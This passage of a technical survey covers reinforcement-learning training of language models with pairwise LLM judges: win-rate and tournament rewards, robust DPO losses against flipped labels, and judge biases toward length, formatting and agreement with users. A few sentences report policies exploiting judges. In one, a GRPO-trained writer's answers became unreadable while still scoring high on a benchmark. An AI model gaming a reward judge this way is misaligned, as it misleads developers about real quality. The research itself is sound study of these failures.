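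Without ties, the average win rate in a group is always one half, however good the answers are, so the average reward can't show whether the policy is improving. Liu and colleagues instead tracked progress by comparing the policy's answers with GPT-4o's.

The main argument for using win rates instead of single scores is that similar answers often get nearly identical scores. GRPO divides by the scores' standard deviation, so scores of 8.02, 8.01, 8.01 and 8.00 give the same advantages as scores of 10, 5, 5 and 0. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, call this an "illusory advantage". When they trained an image generator on single scores, the scores kept rising while the pictures became unnaturally dark or oversaturated, depending on the scoring model.

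They then generated eight images per prompt and used win rates over all pairs as the reward. On a test of how well images match their prompts, the generator's score rose from 61.3 to 69.5, compared with 63.6 for the best version trained on single scores. The win rates also came from a different judge, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of comparing images.

Win rates can still give large positive advantages to answers that are no better than the others. If the judge compares every pair of four equally good answers and must always pick a winner, the six verdicts can't give each answer the same number of wins, because the average is 1.5. Win rates help only if the judge orders close answers more accurately by comparing them than by scoring them, which is true of many judges but not all.

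Single scores can also be spread out with little extra computation. Liu and colleagues averaged all the scores the judge might have given, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the judge gives one answer a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 9, and another a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 7. Their rewards are 8.4 and 7.6. Using only the most likely score would have given both an 8.

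### Reducing the number of comparisons

A group of $G$ answers has $G(G-1)/2$ pairs, so doubling the group size roughly quadruples the number of pairs to compare. Judging each pair in both orders doubles the number of comparisons.

| Method | 4 answers | 8 answers | 16 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score each answer | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Compare every pair | 6 | 28 | 120 |
| Compare each with a fixed outside answer | 4 | 8 | 16 |
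| Compare each with one answer from the group | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| Seeded knockout tournament | 6 | 14 | 30 |

*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's report on one of its open models, describes GRPO training with 128 prompts per step and 16 answers to each. At that scale, comparing every pair of answers to the same prompt would take 15,360 verdicts per step, compared with 2,048 scores if each answer were rated separately. Liu and colleagues found that training with a pairwise judge took about six times as long on the same hardware.

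Some developers compare all pairs of answers to each prompt despite the extra computation. NVIDIA did this to get high-quality rewards for its later model, described in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026). The judge, a fine-tuned Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, reasoned about the strengths and weaknesses of both answers in a pair, scored each for helpfulness, and ranked them. NVIDIA adjusted the rewards to favour shorter answers when quality was equal, because answers otherwise tend to get longer during training.

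Comparing each new answer with a fixed reference answer makes the number of comparisons grow linearly with the number of answers. *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025) uses a stored ground-truth answer as the reference and trains on the judge's verdicts with PPO. PPO's value network has to predict a reward that depends on the reference answer, but the policy isn't given that answer, so the network's input can't match both the judge's and the policy's. GRPO avoids this problem because it has no value network.

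The quality of the reference also matters. *Writing-RL* (2025) reports that weak references, such as the model's own earlier answers, soon stopped producing useful rewards because the model could beat them easily. If each new answer has a 95% chance of beating the reference, all the answers in a group of eight will win about 66% of the time (0.95⁸), and GRPO gets no learning signal from a group in which every reward is the same. A strong reference stays useful longer, but it can't improve along with the policy.

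### Writing-Zero and random references

*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) solved this problem by taking the reference from the current group. For each prompt, the policy writes 16 answers and the algorithm picks one at random as the reference. An answer that beats it gets an advantage of +1, and an answer that doesn't gets −1. The reference improves as the policy does, so it doesn't become outdated.

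In the four-answer example, if B is the reference, A gets +1 while C and D both get −1. The rewards don't reflect that C is better than D, because the judge never compares them. If A is randomly chosen as the reference instead, B also gets −1, although it is the second-best answer. Averaged over all possible references, an answer's reward follows its win rate, so the method replaces the full set of comparisons with an estimate that takes less compute but is noisy.

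If the reference answer is unusually good or bad, nearly all the answers in a group get the same reward, so Jia and colleagues dropped such groups. They kept a group of 16 answers only if at least four beat the reference and at least four lost to it.

They trained one copy of Qwen3-32B-Base to write in Chinese with this random-reference method, and a second copy with GRPO on scores from an ordinary reward model. They then scored the models with a separate reward model, built to match human ratings on their test prompts. The starting model scored 1.23, the GRPO version 2.83 and the random-reference version 3.84. The GRPO version's answers had become largely unreadable, yet it scored 8.87 on a public writing benchmark, compared with 8.29 for the random-reference version.

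The methods performed much more similarly when training began from a supervised fine-tuned model. Over 166 prompts, human evaluators preferred the random-reference version 28 times and the GRPO version 18 times, and called the rest ties. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in five. The random-reference version beat the fine-tuned starting model more clearly, by 47 to 13.

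On one set of creative writing pairs, the pairwise judge agreed with the labels 57.5% of the time, compared with 64.7% for the reward model. Accuracy on stored pairs therefore didn't predict which would train the better writer. However, the two versions also used different training algorithms, so the advantage of the version trained with the judge may not come from the judge. Asking the judge for two verdicts and giving an answer +1 only if it won both barely changed the result, with scores of 3.86 and 3.84.

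### ArenaRL's tournaments

In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), mostly from Alibaba, looked for a way to rank a whole group without comparing every pair. They trained agents that use tools such as map and web search to produce travel plans and research reports. As an agent improves, its attempts become more alike, and the team found that the attempts' scores bunched in a narrow range, such as 0.8 to 0.9 out of 1.

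They measured the noise by scoring the same attempts repeatedly. In the example they report, one attempt's score varied about as much from run to run as scores varied between attempts. In that case, most of the apparent difference between attempts could be random, and GRPO would enlarge it.

They tested five tournament formats, each with groups of eight, on travel planning. The policy was an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model already trained with supervised fine-tuning. The last column shows how often the trained agent's plan beat one from a stronger commercial model, not counting ties.

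| Format | How the ranking works | Comparisons | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round-robin | Every attempt meets every other | 28 | 32.9% |
| Seeded single elimination | A preliminary ranking sets up a knockout | 14 | 32.5% |
| Double elimination | Random initial pairings, out after two losses | 14 | 30.2% |
| Swiss system | Attempts with equal records meet over about three rounds | 12 | 28.3% |
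| Reference only | Each attempt meets one reference attempt | 7 | 27.8% |
| No reinforcement learning | – | – | 16.4% |

Seeding makes it less likely that an unlucky pairing eliminates a good attempt early. In a random knockout of four, the two best attempts meet in the first round one time in three, and the loser then finishes no higher than third. The seeded format first ranks the attempts by comparing each with a reference, which the policy writes by always choosing the most probable next token. It then pairs the highest seed with the lowest, the second-highest with the second-lowest, and so on.

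An attempt's rank depends on how far it gets in the tournament, and average score breaks ties between attempts that lose in the same round. The ranks become evenly spaced rewards from 1 to 0. If the tournament ranks A, B, C and D correctly, their rewards and advantages are the same as with correct win rates.

Seeded single elimination nearly matched the round-robin with half the comparisons. The exact order of the formats is less certain. The test had only 250 queries, so a win rate near 30% has a standard error of about 3 points, and the 2.3-point lead over double elimination could be chance. All five formats clearly improved on the starting model.

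For the main experiment, the team used the seeded format and increased the travel groups to 16. The last row of this table shows the average score on three writing benchmarks.

| Test | Before reinforcement learning | GRPO with single scores | ArenaRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning (win rate) | 16.4% | 16.4% | 41.8% |
| Research reports (win rate) | 16.7% | 25.2% | 64.3% |
| Research tasks with a valid answer | 32% | 17% | 99% |
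| Writing (average score) | 72.2 | 73.6 | 80.3 |

The large gap in travel planning can't be attributed to tournaments alone. ArenaRL's judge received the entire trajectory, including the agent's reasoning and tool calls, while the judge for the GRPO baseline received only the final answer. The final tests assessed both trajectories and answers, so ArenaRL's reward was closer to what they measured. A fairer baseline would have scored each full trajectory separately.

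The research results suggest that the baseline had other problems. Single-score training lowered the share of tasks with a valid answer from 32% to 17%, even though a missing answer is easy to detect without seeing the trajectory. The writing tasks involve no tools, so the judge's extra information should matter less there. ArenaRL's lead on them was smaller but still substantial.

The choice of evaluators may also have favoured ArenaRL. Qwen3-Max judged its training tournaments and was one of two models that judged the travel and research tests. Zhang and colleagues found that the models' evaluations agreed with human ones 73.9% of the time. This makes it unlikely that the judge's preferences explain the whole 25-point gain in travel planning, but it doesn't show how large the gain would be with human evaluators. It also doesn't rule out that the policy learned to exploit the judge, as happened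 with pairwise judges in the experiments by Liu and colleagues.

### Changing only the reward

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested tournaments more fairly in *Tournament-GRPO*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write research reports and varied only how they turned the judge's assessments into rewards, keeping the judge, data and number of answers the same for every method.

In their simplest tournament, the judge compares eight reports in random pairs, and the winners advance until one remains. Each win earns a point. The team repeated the tournament up to eight times per prompt with new pairings, then added up the points. They also tried groups of four with two winners each. The table shows scores on a benchmark for research reports, on which the starting model scored 32.1.

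| Reward | After one pass over the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score per report | 38.6 | 32.1 |
| Separate scores for each criterion | 42.8 | 41.2 |
| Win rate over all pairs | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Average of ten tournament versions | 47.1 | 51.8 |
| Best tournament version | 52.3 | 55.1 |

Comparisons beat both scoring methods, even with the same judge. But the tournaments' advantage over ordinary win rates is much less clear. The paper emphasises the best of ten versions, while the average version was only about one point ahead of the win rate. Each version was trained once, and the results varied widely. Three repeats scored 6 points higher than four repeats after the first pass, but 7 points lower after the second. The same judge also scored the final reports, so the gains may partly reflect its preferences.

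Replacing win rates with three repeated tournaments cut training from 89 hours to 68. But training still took 60 hours with a single tournament, compared with 11 hours with scoring, even though the tournament needed seven judge calls per prompt and scoring needed eight. The number of calls is a poor guide to training time because each comparison involves reading two long reports and each round has to wait for the previous one.

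Single scores can also work better than the table suggests. A method called GDPO normalises the scores for each criterion separately before combining them, so a criterion on which the reports differ only slightly still affects the reward. After two passes, GDPO reached 50.7 without any comparisons, the same result as using the win rate over all pairs.

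## What random judge errors do to the trained model

Every judge picks the wrong winner on some pairs. How much harm a wrong verdict does depends first on how the developer uses it.

### One wrong verdict

In supervised fine-tuning, a wrong verdict can add a bad training example or remove a good one. If Arena Learning's judge wrongly marks WizardLM-β's answer as the loser, the model learns to imitate an answer worse than its own. If the judge wrongly marks it as the winner, the pipeline drops a prompt the model could have learned from.

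Imitating the wrong answer may do little harm when the opponent is much stronger, since even its weaker answers are usually competent. But if one training example in five is an answer that should have lost, the model learns to write such answers about a fifth of the time, however many examples it sees.

In DPO, a wrong verdict reverses the direction of that pair's gradient. At the start of training, one reversed pair cancels one correct pair of the same kind, but reversed pairs gain relative weight as the policy learns. Once the policy predicts the right winner with a probability of 0.9, a correct label has a weight of 0.1 in the gradient and a reversed one has a weight of 0.9, so one reversed label cancels nine correct ones.

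In PPO, each verdict is one of many labels that train the reward model. Suppose 100 pairs each contain one answer that follows the instruction and one that ignores it, and the judge is wrong on 10 of them. If the reward model gives every pair the same score gap, the best-fitting gap is ln(90/10), or 2.20, in favor of the answer that follows the instruction. An eleventh mistake reduces the gap to 2.09, and PPO still rewards following the instruction.

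### How a flip rate shrinks the learned preference

The earlier formula for a model's win rate under judge errors also applies to a single pair. If $p$ is now the true probability that answer A beats answer B, and $e$ is the chance that the label is the wrong way round, A's observed win probability is

$$p_{\text{obs}} = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2e)\big(p-\tfrac{1}{2}\big)$$

Random flips don't change the direction of the preference as long as the flip rate $e$ is below 50%, but they shrink the learned reward gap. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap is $\ln(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is the probability that response A beats response B. If $p$ is 0.95 and the judge flips 20% of its verdicts, the observed probability is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77, and the gap falls from 2.94 to 1.21. Even if A always deserved to win, its observed probability would be only $1-e$, so the gap can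 never exceed $\ln((1-e)/e)$.

| Flip rate | Observed probability when the true one is 0.95 | Learned gap | Largest possible gap | Data needed, relative to clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.95 | 2.94 | no limit | 1 |
| 10% | 0.86 | 1.82 | 2.20 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 0.77 | 1.21 | 1.39 | 2.8 |
| 30% | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 6.3 |
| 40% | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 25 |

Random flips shrink large reward gaps proportionally more than small ones. At a 20% flip rate, the gap shrinks by 59% when the true preference probability is 0.95, but by about 40% when it is 0.6. A reward model trained on such labels therefore understates how bad the worst answers are. A weaker KL penalty can't fully compensate for this, as it could if every gap shrank by the same factor.

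The last column of the table is $1/(1-2e)^2$. Flips shrink A's lead over 50% by a factor of $1-2e$, while the random variation in each label stays about the same. Distinguishing a 60% preference from an even split by two standard errors takes about 100 clean labels. With 20% flips, the lead falls from 10 points to 6, and the same test takes about 280 labels. With 40% flips, the lead falls to 2 points, and the test takes 2,500 labels.

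Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derived the same factor for a simplified class of policies. They proved that $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as much data is enough to give the same guarantee on the trained policy's reward as error-free verdicts would, if the developer knows the flip rate and corrects the loss for it.

These calculations assume that the errors average out. A preference dataset usually has only one label per pair, so averaging depends on the model treating similar pairs alike. A large model that trains on the same pairs several times can instead memorise individual labels, including the wrong ones. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how much harm flipped labels do in practice.

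### Experiments with flipped labels

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) ran the most detailed early test in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. They used a reward model with 11 billion parameters as the gold judge, which defined the correct label for every pair. A T5 model with 770 million parameters wrote eight answers to each prompt, and the researchers grouped these into four pairs. They then reversed between 5% and 50% of the labels, trained the T5 model with DPO, and had the gold judge compare its answers with those of the starting model.

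Up to a flip rate of 30%, each additional 10 percentage points lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. At 45%, the trained model beat the starting model more than half the time, but at 50%, training made the model worse. This pattern fits the formula, in which the data needed grows about sixfold as the flip rate rises from 0% to 30%, and another sixteenfold from 30% to 45%.

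Newer models show the same decline. In *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-3-1.7B on a dialogue dataset and a summarisation dataset, after reversing 0%, 20% or 40% of the preference labels. GPT-5 compared the trained models' outputs with those of the supervised models they started from. Averaged over the four combinations of model and dataset, the trained models' win rate was 76.7% with no labels reversed, 69.7% with 20% reversed and 59.7% with 40% reversed.

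They also trained reward models on the same labels and had each pick the best of 20 answers from the starting model. The average win rate of the chosen answers fell from 76.0% to 71.6% and then to 61.5%. By this measure, averaging labels in a reward model gave only slightly more protection than DPO. The team did not run reinforcement learning with these reward models, so the test doesn't show how the models' mistakes would affect a policy trained on their scores.

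Both datasets already contained wrong labels before any were flipped, so their total error rates were higher than 20% and 40%. If a quarter of the original labels were wrong, flipping 20% at random would raise the error rate to 35%, and flipping 40% would raise it to 45%.

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, used a more sensitive comparison. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs with some of the labels flipped, and compared each model with a twin trained on the unflipped labels. A reward model picked the winners on 2,000 prompts. Averaged over three training runs, the DPO model's win rate against its twin was 45.9% with 10% of labels flipped, 41.7% with 20% and 34.5% with 30%.

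Harm at low flip rates is easier to see here than in the 2024 experiment because the opponent is stronger. A trained model beats its own starting point so often that a moderate loss of quality changes few results, but any loss shows up against a model trained the same way on unflipped labels. A developer who only checks that training improved the model could easily miss the harm from 20% flips. The unflipped labels came from GPT-4's scores, so even the model trained on them had learned from some wrong verdicts.

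### Corrected losses with one flip rate for all pairs

Several methods change the DPO loss to account for wrong labels. The loss is $L(z) = -\log\sigma(z)$, where $z$ is the β-weighted gap inside the sigmoid. Reversing a label turns $L(z)$ into $L(-z)$.

Label smoothing, which Eric Mitchell proposed for DPO in 2023, treats every label as having a chance $e$ of being wrong:

$$L_{\text{smooth}} = (1-e)\,L(z) + e\,L(-z)$$

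Smoothing stops the policy from becoming extremely confident about any label, because the loss on a label is lowest when the policy gives it probability $1-e$. But smoothing adds to the shrinkage, because averaged over the data it has the same effect as flipping a further share $e$ of the labels. In the earlier example, 20% flips reduced the gap from 2.94 to 1.21, and smoothing at 20% would reduce it further to 0.67.

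Robust DPO, the method of Ray Chowdhury and colleagues, subtracts the reversed loss instead of adding it:

$$L_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-e)\,L(z) - e\,L(-z)}{1-2e}$$

Suppose $z$ is 1 for the true order, so the ordinary loss is 0.31 for a correct label and 1.31 for a reversed one. When $e$ is 0.2, the robust loss is −0.02 for the correct label and 1.65 for the reversed one. Averaged over 80% correct and 20% reversed labels, the robust loss is 0.31, which equals the ordinary loss for a correct label. This equality holds for every value of $z$, so the flips no longer bias the average loss.

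The correction strengthens every update by adding $e/(1-2e)$ to each pair's weight, where $e$ is the flip rate. At a flip rate of 20%, it adds one third. This strengthens the wrong updates from reversed pairs as well as the right ones from correct pairs, but there are more correct pairs. Because the weight never falls to zero, training also keeps updating the policy on pairs it has already learned, so memorised errors remain a serious problem.

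On a simple task, completing film reviews with a positive tone, robust DPO fully offset the effect of flipped labels. With 40% of labels flipped, the average reward after 1,000 steps was 0.88 with DPO and 0.99 with robust DPO, the same as with clean labels. Applying the correction to a reward model raised PPO's result from 0.78 to 0.94. The researchers kept only pairs with a clear difference in tone, which made the task easier than most preference training.

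Wang and colleagues correct the prediction instead. Their loss, called unbiased DPO, converts the policy's predicted probability into the one that a noisy judge would produce, then compares that with the label:

$$L_{\text{unbiased}} = -\log\big[(1-e)\,\sigma(z) + e\,\sigma(-z)\big]$$

This loss gives little weight to a label when the policy strongly favours the other response. If the policy gives the labelled winner only a 5% chance, the weight is about 0.12 with $e$ at 0.2, compared with 0.95 under DPO.

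The team proved that setting $e$ too high does no harm if the better answer would always win without noise. This would be useful because developers rarely know the exact flip rate. But when people are truly divided, an overestimate exaggerates the preference. If 70% of people prefer A and no labels are flipped, assuming 20% flips trains the policy to predict 83%.

*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) introduces Dr. DPO, which doesn't require choosing a flip rate. It weights each pair by $\sigma(z)^{1/\beta'}$, where $\beta'$ controls how strongly it discounts pairs whose labels have a low predicted probability under the policy. At the default of 1, a pair with a predicted probability of 5% gets the same push as one at 95%, whereas DPO pushes 19 times as hard on the pair at 5%. This protects the policy from reversed labels, but it also weakens the effect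 of correct labels that contradict the policy's predictions.

The table shows the average win rates from the experiments by Wang's team, who tuned every method.

| Loss | 0% added flips | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 76.7 | 69.7 | 59.7 |
| Label smoothing | 73.7 | 68.0 | 59.8 |
| Robust DPO | 84.3 | 79.5 | 75.0 |
| Dr. DPO | 84.5 | 82.6 | 75.8 |
| Unbiased DPO | 86.3 | 85.0 | 76.8 |

Robust DPO, Dr. DPO and unbiased DPO each lost about 9 points as added label flips rose from 0% to 40%, while DPO lost 17, so they prevented almost half of the damage. They also scored 8 to 10 points higher than DPO with no added flips. Errors in the original labels may explain part of this lead, but these loss functions also change how strongly and how long the policy trains on each pair, which could help even with perfect labels.

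In the experiments by Wu and colleagues, Dr. DPO likewise had most of its advantage without flipped labels. They trained Pythia-2.8B, an older open model, and measured how often it ranked held-out dialogue pairs correctly. Flipping 40% of the labels lowered accuracy by almost the same amount for both methods, from 63.6% to 55.2% for DPO and from 66.2% to 58.8% for Dr. DPO. Dr. DPO's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 56.7% to 61.7% with the flips. More wrong labels are unlikely to have improved the model, which suggests that win rates in these tests can vary by several points for other reasons.

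### Corrections for individual pairs

A single flip rate doesn't identify which labels are wrong. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) estimates this from the policy's own predictions. After a period of ordinary DPO, it compares each pair's $z$ with the recent average. A high value counts as evidence that the label is correct, a very low value that it is reversed, and a value near the average that the pair is a tie. The loss uses these estimates to weight a push toward the labeled preference, a push toward the opposite preference, and a penalty on any strong preference.

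RW-DPO, the method of Luo and colleagues, gives each pair a reliability between 0 and 1. A pair at 1 is used for training as usual, a pair at 0.5 has no effect, and a pair at 0 trains the policy to prefer the response the judge rejected. The method begins with a full DPO run, then alternates between updating the reliabilities and training the policy. Most pairs stay at exactly 1, because the method lowers a pair's reliability only when the policy clearly contradicts the judge's verdict.

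The next table gives each method's win rate against DPO trained on unflipped labels, from the same experiment on UltraFeedback. Label smoothing and robust DPO received the true flip rate.

| Loss | 10% flips | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| Label smoothing | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| Robust DPO | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

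Label smoothing did worse than plain DPO, as the averaging argument predicts. Smoothing at 10% when 10% of the verdicts are flipped should act like a flip rate of 18%, and its win rate of 43.9% is between plain DPO's win rates at 10% and 20% flips. Robust DPO recovered about 85% of the win rate lost at 10% flips, but only 35% at 30% flips, even though it was given the exact flip rate.

PLC-DPO and RW-DPO kept their win rates above 50% at every flip rate, but they may not have done so by finding the wrong labels. With 30% flips, 30% of PLC-DPO's correction fell on reversed pairs, the same share as if it had been spread at random. RW-DPO was more selective, with 51% of its correction on reversed pairs. It flagged about 30% of the reversed labels and 11% to 13% of the correct ones. Both methods also beat DPO with no flips, with win rates of 53.8% and 52.8%, so much of their benefit may come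 from restraining DPO in general.

PLC-DPO did better at finding reversed labels in a test by its creators, Cho and colleagues. With 20% of labels reversed, it gave a reversed pair a higher "reversed" score than an unreversed one 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They also tested the effect of ties, which are pairs of equally scored answers. Against DPO trained on the same data, PLC-DPO won about 58% of comparisons with no ties added and 68.5% when ties replaced 30% of the pairs.

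Even the best possible method couldn't find every wrong label. Luo and colleagues considered a detector that knows the true preference probabilities and sees one label for each pair of responses, A and B, with reversed and correct labels equally common. The detector is wrong 5% of the time when A has a 95% chance of winning, because a label for B is probably reversed, but 40% of the time when A has a 60% chance, because a label for B could easily be a real preference.

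More labels for the same pair would help, but labels from different judges are not fully independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.17 between different judges' errors. At that correlation, averaging five judges reduces random error about as much as averaging three independent ones would, and adding more judges could never reduce it further than about six independent ones would.

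### Real errors fall on close and difficult pairs

The main weakness of these experiments is that they reverse labels at random, so an obvious pair is as likely to be mislabeled as a close one. Real judges are much more accurate on obvious pairs.

Gao and colleagues also simulated errors that depend on the difference between the answers. In one version, the chance of a wrong label rose as the gold judge's two scores got closer. In another, they added random noise to each score before comparing them. At the same overall flip rate, both kinds of error did about as much harm as random flips. This is surprising, since preferring the slightly worse of two similar answers should do little harm. One possible reason is that one small model wrote both answers, so most pairs were fairly close in quality. The gold judge's confidence was below 80% on more than half of the pairs.

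The kind of error did affect which remedy worked. Removing the pairs with less than 80% confidence improved the results for both kinds of simulated close-pair errors, even though this discarded more than half of the data. It didn't help with random flips, because the remaining labels were wrong just as often. A stronger KL penalty and more dropout, a standard method against overfitting, didn't help with any kind of error.

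But the filter used the gold judge's confidence, which a developer wouldn't have, and a weaker judge's confidence can be misleading. On the adversarial part of LLMBar, Mukherjee and Sitaram found that the size of a judge's preference was slightly worse than chance at separating its correct verdicts from its mistakes, so keeping only the confident verdicts wouldn't have produced cleaner data.

Two answers can be hard to judge even when they are far apart in quality, as when one answer to a difficult mathematics question is right and the other is wrong. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025), which uses a judge to choose between competing prompts, suggests that much of its judge's noise comes from harder tasks. The method overtook a rival on a geometry task when Claude 4.5 replaced Llama 3.3 as the judge. No model was fine-tuned on these verdicts, so the result only indicates where the errors occur,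 not how they affect a trained model.

A judge with a low overall error rate can still teach the policy the wrong preference on difficult pairs. Suppose a judge is wrong on 10% of ordinary pairs and 60% of difficult ones, and one pair in ten is difficult. Its overall error rate is only 15%. But on a difficult pair where A should win 95% of the time, the judge picks A only 41% of the time, so the policy learns to prefer B. More data of the same kind would make the policy more likely to learn this wrong preference, and a loss corrected for a 15% error rate would strengthen it.

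Mukherjee and Sitaram tested training on a real judge's mistakes. They made three sets of labels for the same pairs, using the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge, the outputs of a small classifier that reads the judge's internal activations, and the correct answers. They then trained small models with DPO on each set and measured how often the models ranked held-out pairs correctly.

| Pairs | Trained model | Judge's verdicts | Classifier's labels | Correct labels |
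|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, adversarial | 1.5B | 46.3% | 78.7% | 82.5% |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 3B | 62.5% | 77.5% | 86.3% |
| RewardBench 2 | 1.5B | 90.6% | 93.1% | 96.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 3B | 92.3% | 93.4% | 96.3% |

On the adversarial pairs, the judge's labels were only 53% correct, and the smaller model trained on them did no better than guessing. On RewardBench 2, the judge's mistakes lowered scores by 4 to 5 points. The LLMBar test had only 80 pairs, so a difference of a few points on it could be chance, but the 36-point gap for the smaller model is far too large to be.

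The test may measure length more than quality in general. A rule based only on length picks the correct answer on 80% of the adversarial LLMBar pairs and 96% of the RewardBench 2 pairs, close to the scores of the smaller model trained on correct labels. That model could have learned little more than which length tends to win. Because the judges are biased towards longer answers, their mistakes on the adversarial pairs also don't cancel out as random flips would.

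## How a judge's consistent biases reach the trained model and its test scores

Random errors weaken the preference a model learns but rarely reverse it. A consistent bias can reverse it. Suppose a judge gives longer answers a bonus, so that its hidden score for an answer is

$$s(x,y) = q(x,y) + b\,\ell(y)$$

where $q$ is true quality, $\ell$ is length and $b$ is the bonus per unit of length. If the verdicts follow the Bradley-Terry model, a reward model with enough data learns this whole score, bonus included. The policy that maximises it under the KL penalty is

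$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{q(x,y)/\beta}\; e^{b\,\ell(y)/\beta}$$

Without the last factor, this is the policy that training on an unbiased judge's verdicts would produce. That factor raises an answer's probability exponentially with its length. DPO has the same optimum, so skipping the reward model doesn't avoid the problem.

Suppose a model starts out giving a short answer half the time and a long one the other half. The short answer is better by 0.2, but the judge adds 0.5 to the long one's score, so it scores the long one 0.3 higher. With β at 0.1, the optimum depends on the judge as follows.

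| Judge | Long answer wins | Long answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 45% | 12% |
| Unbiased, with 20% of verdicts flipped at random | 47% | 23% |
| Length bonus of 0.5 | 57% | 95% |

The flipped verdicts weaken the preference for the short answer, while the bonus turns it into a strong preference for the long one. More data makes the bonus more harmful. With 100 comparisons, the short answer would still win a majority by luck about one time in fifteen, but with 10,000 it almost never would, so the model would almost certainly learn the wrong preference.

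A stronger KL penalty doesn't separate the length bonus from quality either. Raising β to 1 cuts the share of long answers from 95% to 57% with the biased judge, but it weakens the effect of training on an unbiased judge just as much, raising that share from 12% to 45%. The developer also can't remove the length bias by randomising the order of the answers, as with position bias, because an answer keeps its length wherever it appears in the prompt.

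The bonus determines the verdict only when the two answers are close in quality. If the short answer were better by 2 instead of 0.2, the judge would prefer it despite the bonus. Two answers from the same policy are often close in quality, so a bias determines many verdicts in on-policy training.

### How large the biases are

To measure a bias, researchers change one feature of an answer and keep the rest the same. Soumik tested for length bias by comparing answers with padded versions about 2.8 times as long, and for formatting bias by comparing the same content in markdown (headings, bold text and lists) and in plain prose. A score of 1 means the judge always preferred the longer or formatted version, and −1 means it never did.

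| Judge | Length | Formatting |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

All five judges prefer formatted answers, but some prefer longer answers and others prefer shorter ones. Every judge except GPT-4o chose the markdown version 73% to 97% of the time, while two people who compared 30 of the pairs chose it 57% of the time on average. Some preference for formatting may be reasonable, since it can make an answer easier to read.

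Some judges also favour length more than people do in ordinary answers. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analysed 12,249 comparisons of answers to scientific questions. After accounting for differences in content and citations, they found no significant effect of length on researchers' choices, but Gemma 3 and Qwen3 strongly favoured longer answers. Skywork-Critic, a model trained specifically to judge, hardly favoured them. However, it strongly marked down answers with many citations, which people did only mildly.

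A bias matters most when it makes a judge choose the worse answer. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) rewrote human-labelled pairs so that the worse answer had a tempting feature, such as agreeing with a user's false belief, and the better one lacked it. They then counted how many of a judge's correct verdicts became wrong. The last two rows are for reward models.

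| Judge | Accuracy before rewriting | Reversed by length | By formatting | By agreement with the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 69.1% | 66.0% | 41.1% | 39.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.8% | 41.2% | 22.4% | 26.9% |
| o4-mini | 83.8% | 30.5% | 13.7% | 14.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.9% | 11.2% | 22.1% | 8.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 83.1% | 38.2% | 35.2% | 19.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 83.0% | 15.5% | 20.4% | 13.7% |

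The two reward models are equally accurate on the original pairs, but changing the length of the responses reverses more than twice as many of one model's correct verdicts as of the other's. A developer who compared only their accuracy would have no reason to choose the model less affected by length.

Some of these reversals are probably not due to bias. Across all twelve biases in the test, rewriting changed 384 of Claude's verdicts from correct to wrong, but it also changed 291 from wrong to correct, which a bias towards the worse answer can't explain. GPT-3.5's counts were 1,087 and 118, a much clearer sign of bias. These judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

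Judges' bias towards their own model family looks smaller. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a Gemma judge gave a smaller Gemma model a win rate 3.8% higher than the average across judges, and a Llama judge favoured a smaller Llama model by 2.6%. This bias can become much larger when a model trains on the judge's writing.

### From the judge's preference to the model's habits

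Geng and colleagues showed how far a small, consistent preference can push a model. They wrote answers with different numbers of bold section headers, chose the winners by header count alone, without a judge, and trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the results.

| Training | Headers per answer |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitating answers with 3 headers | 4.4 |
| Imitating answers with 9 headers | 24.6 |
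| DPO, 3 headers preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headers preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, both answers with 3 headers | 6.1 |

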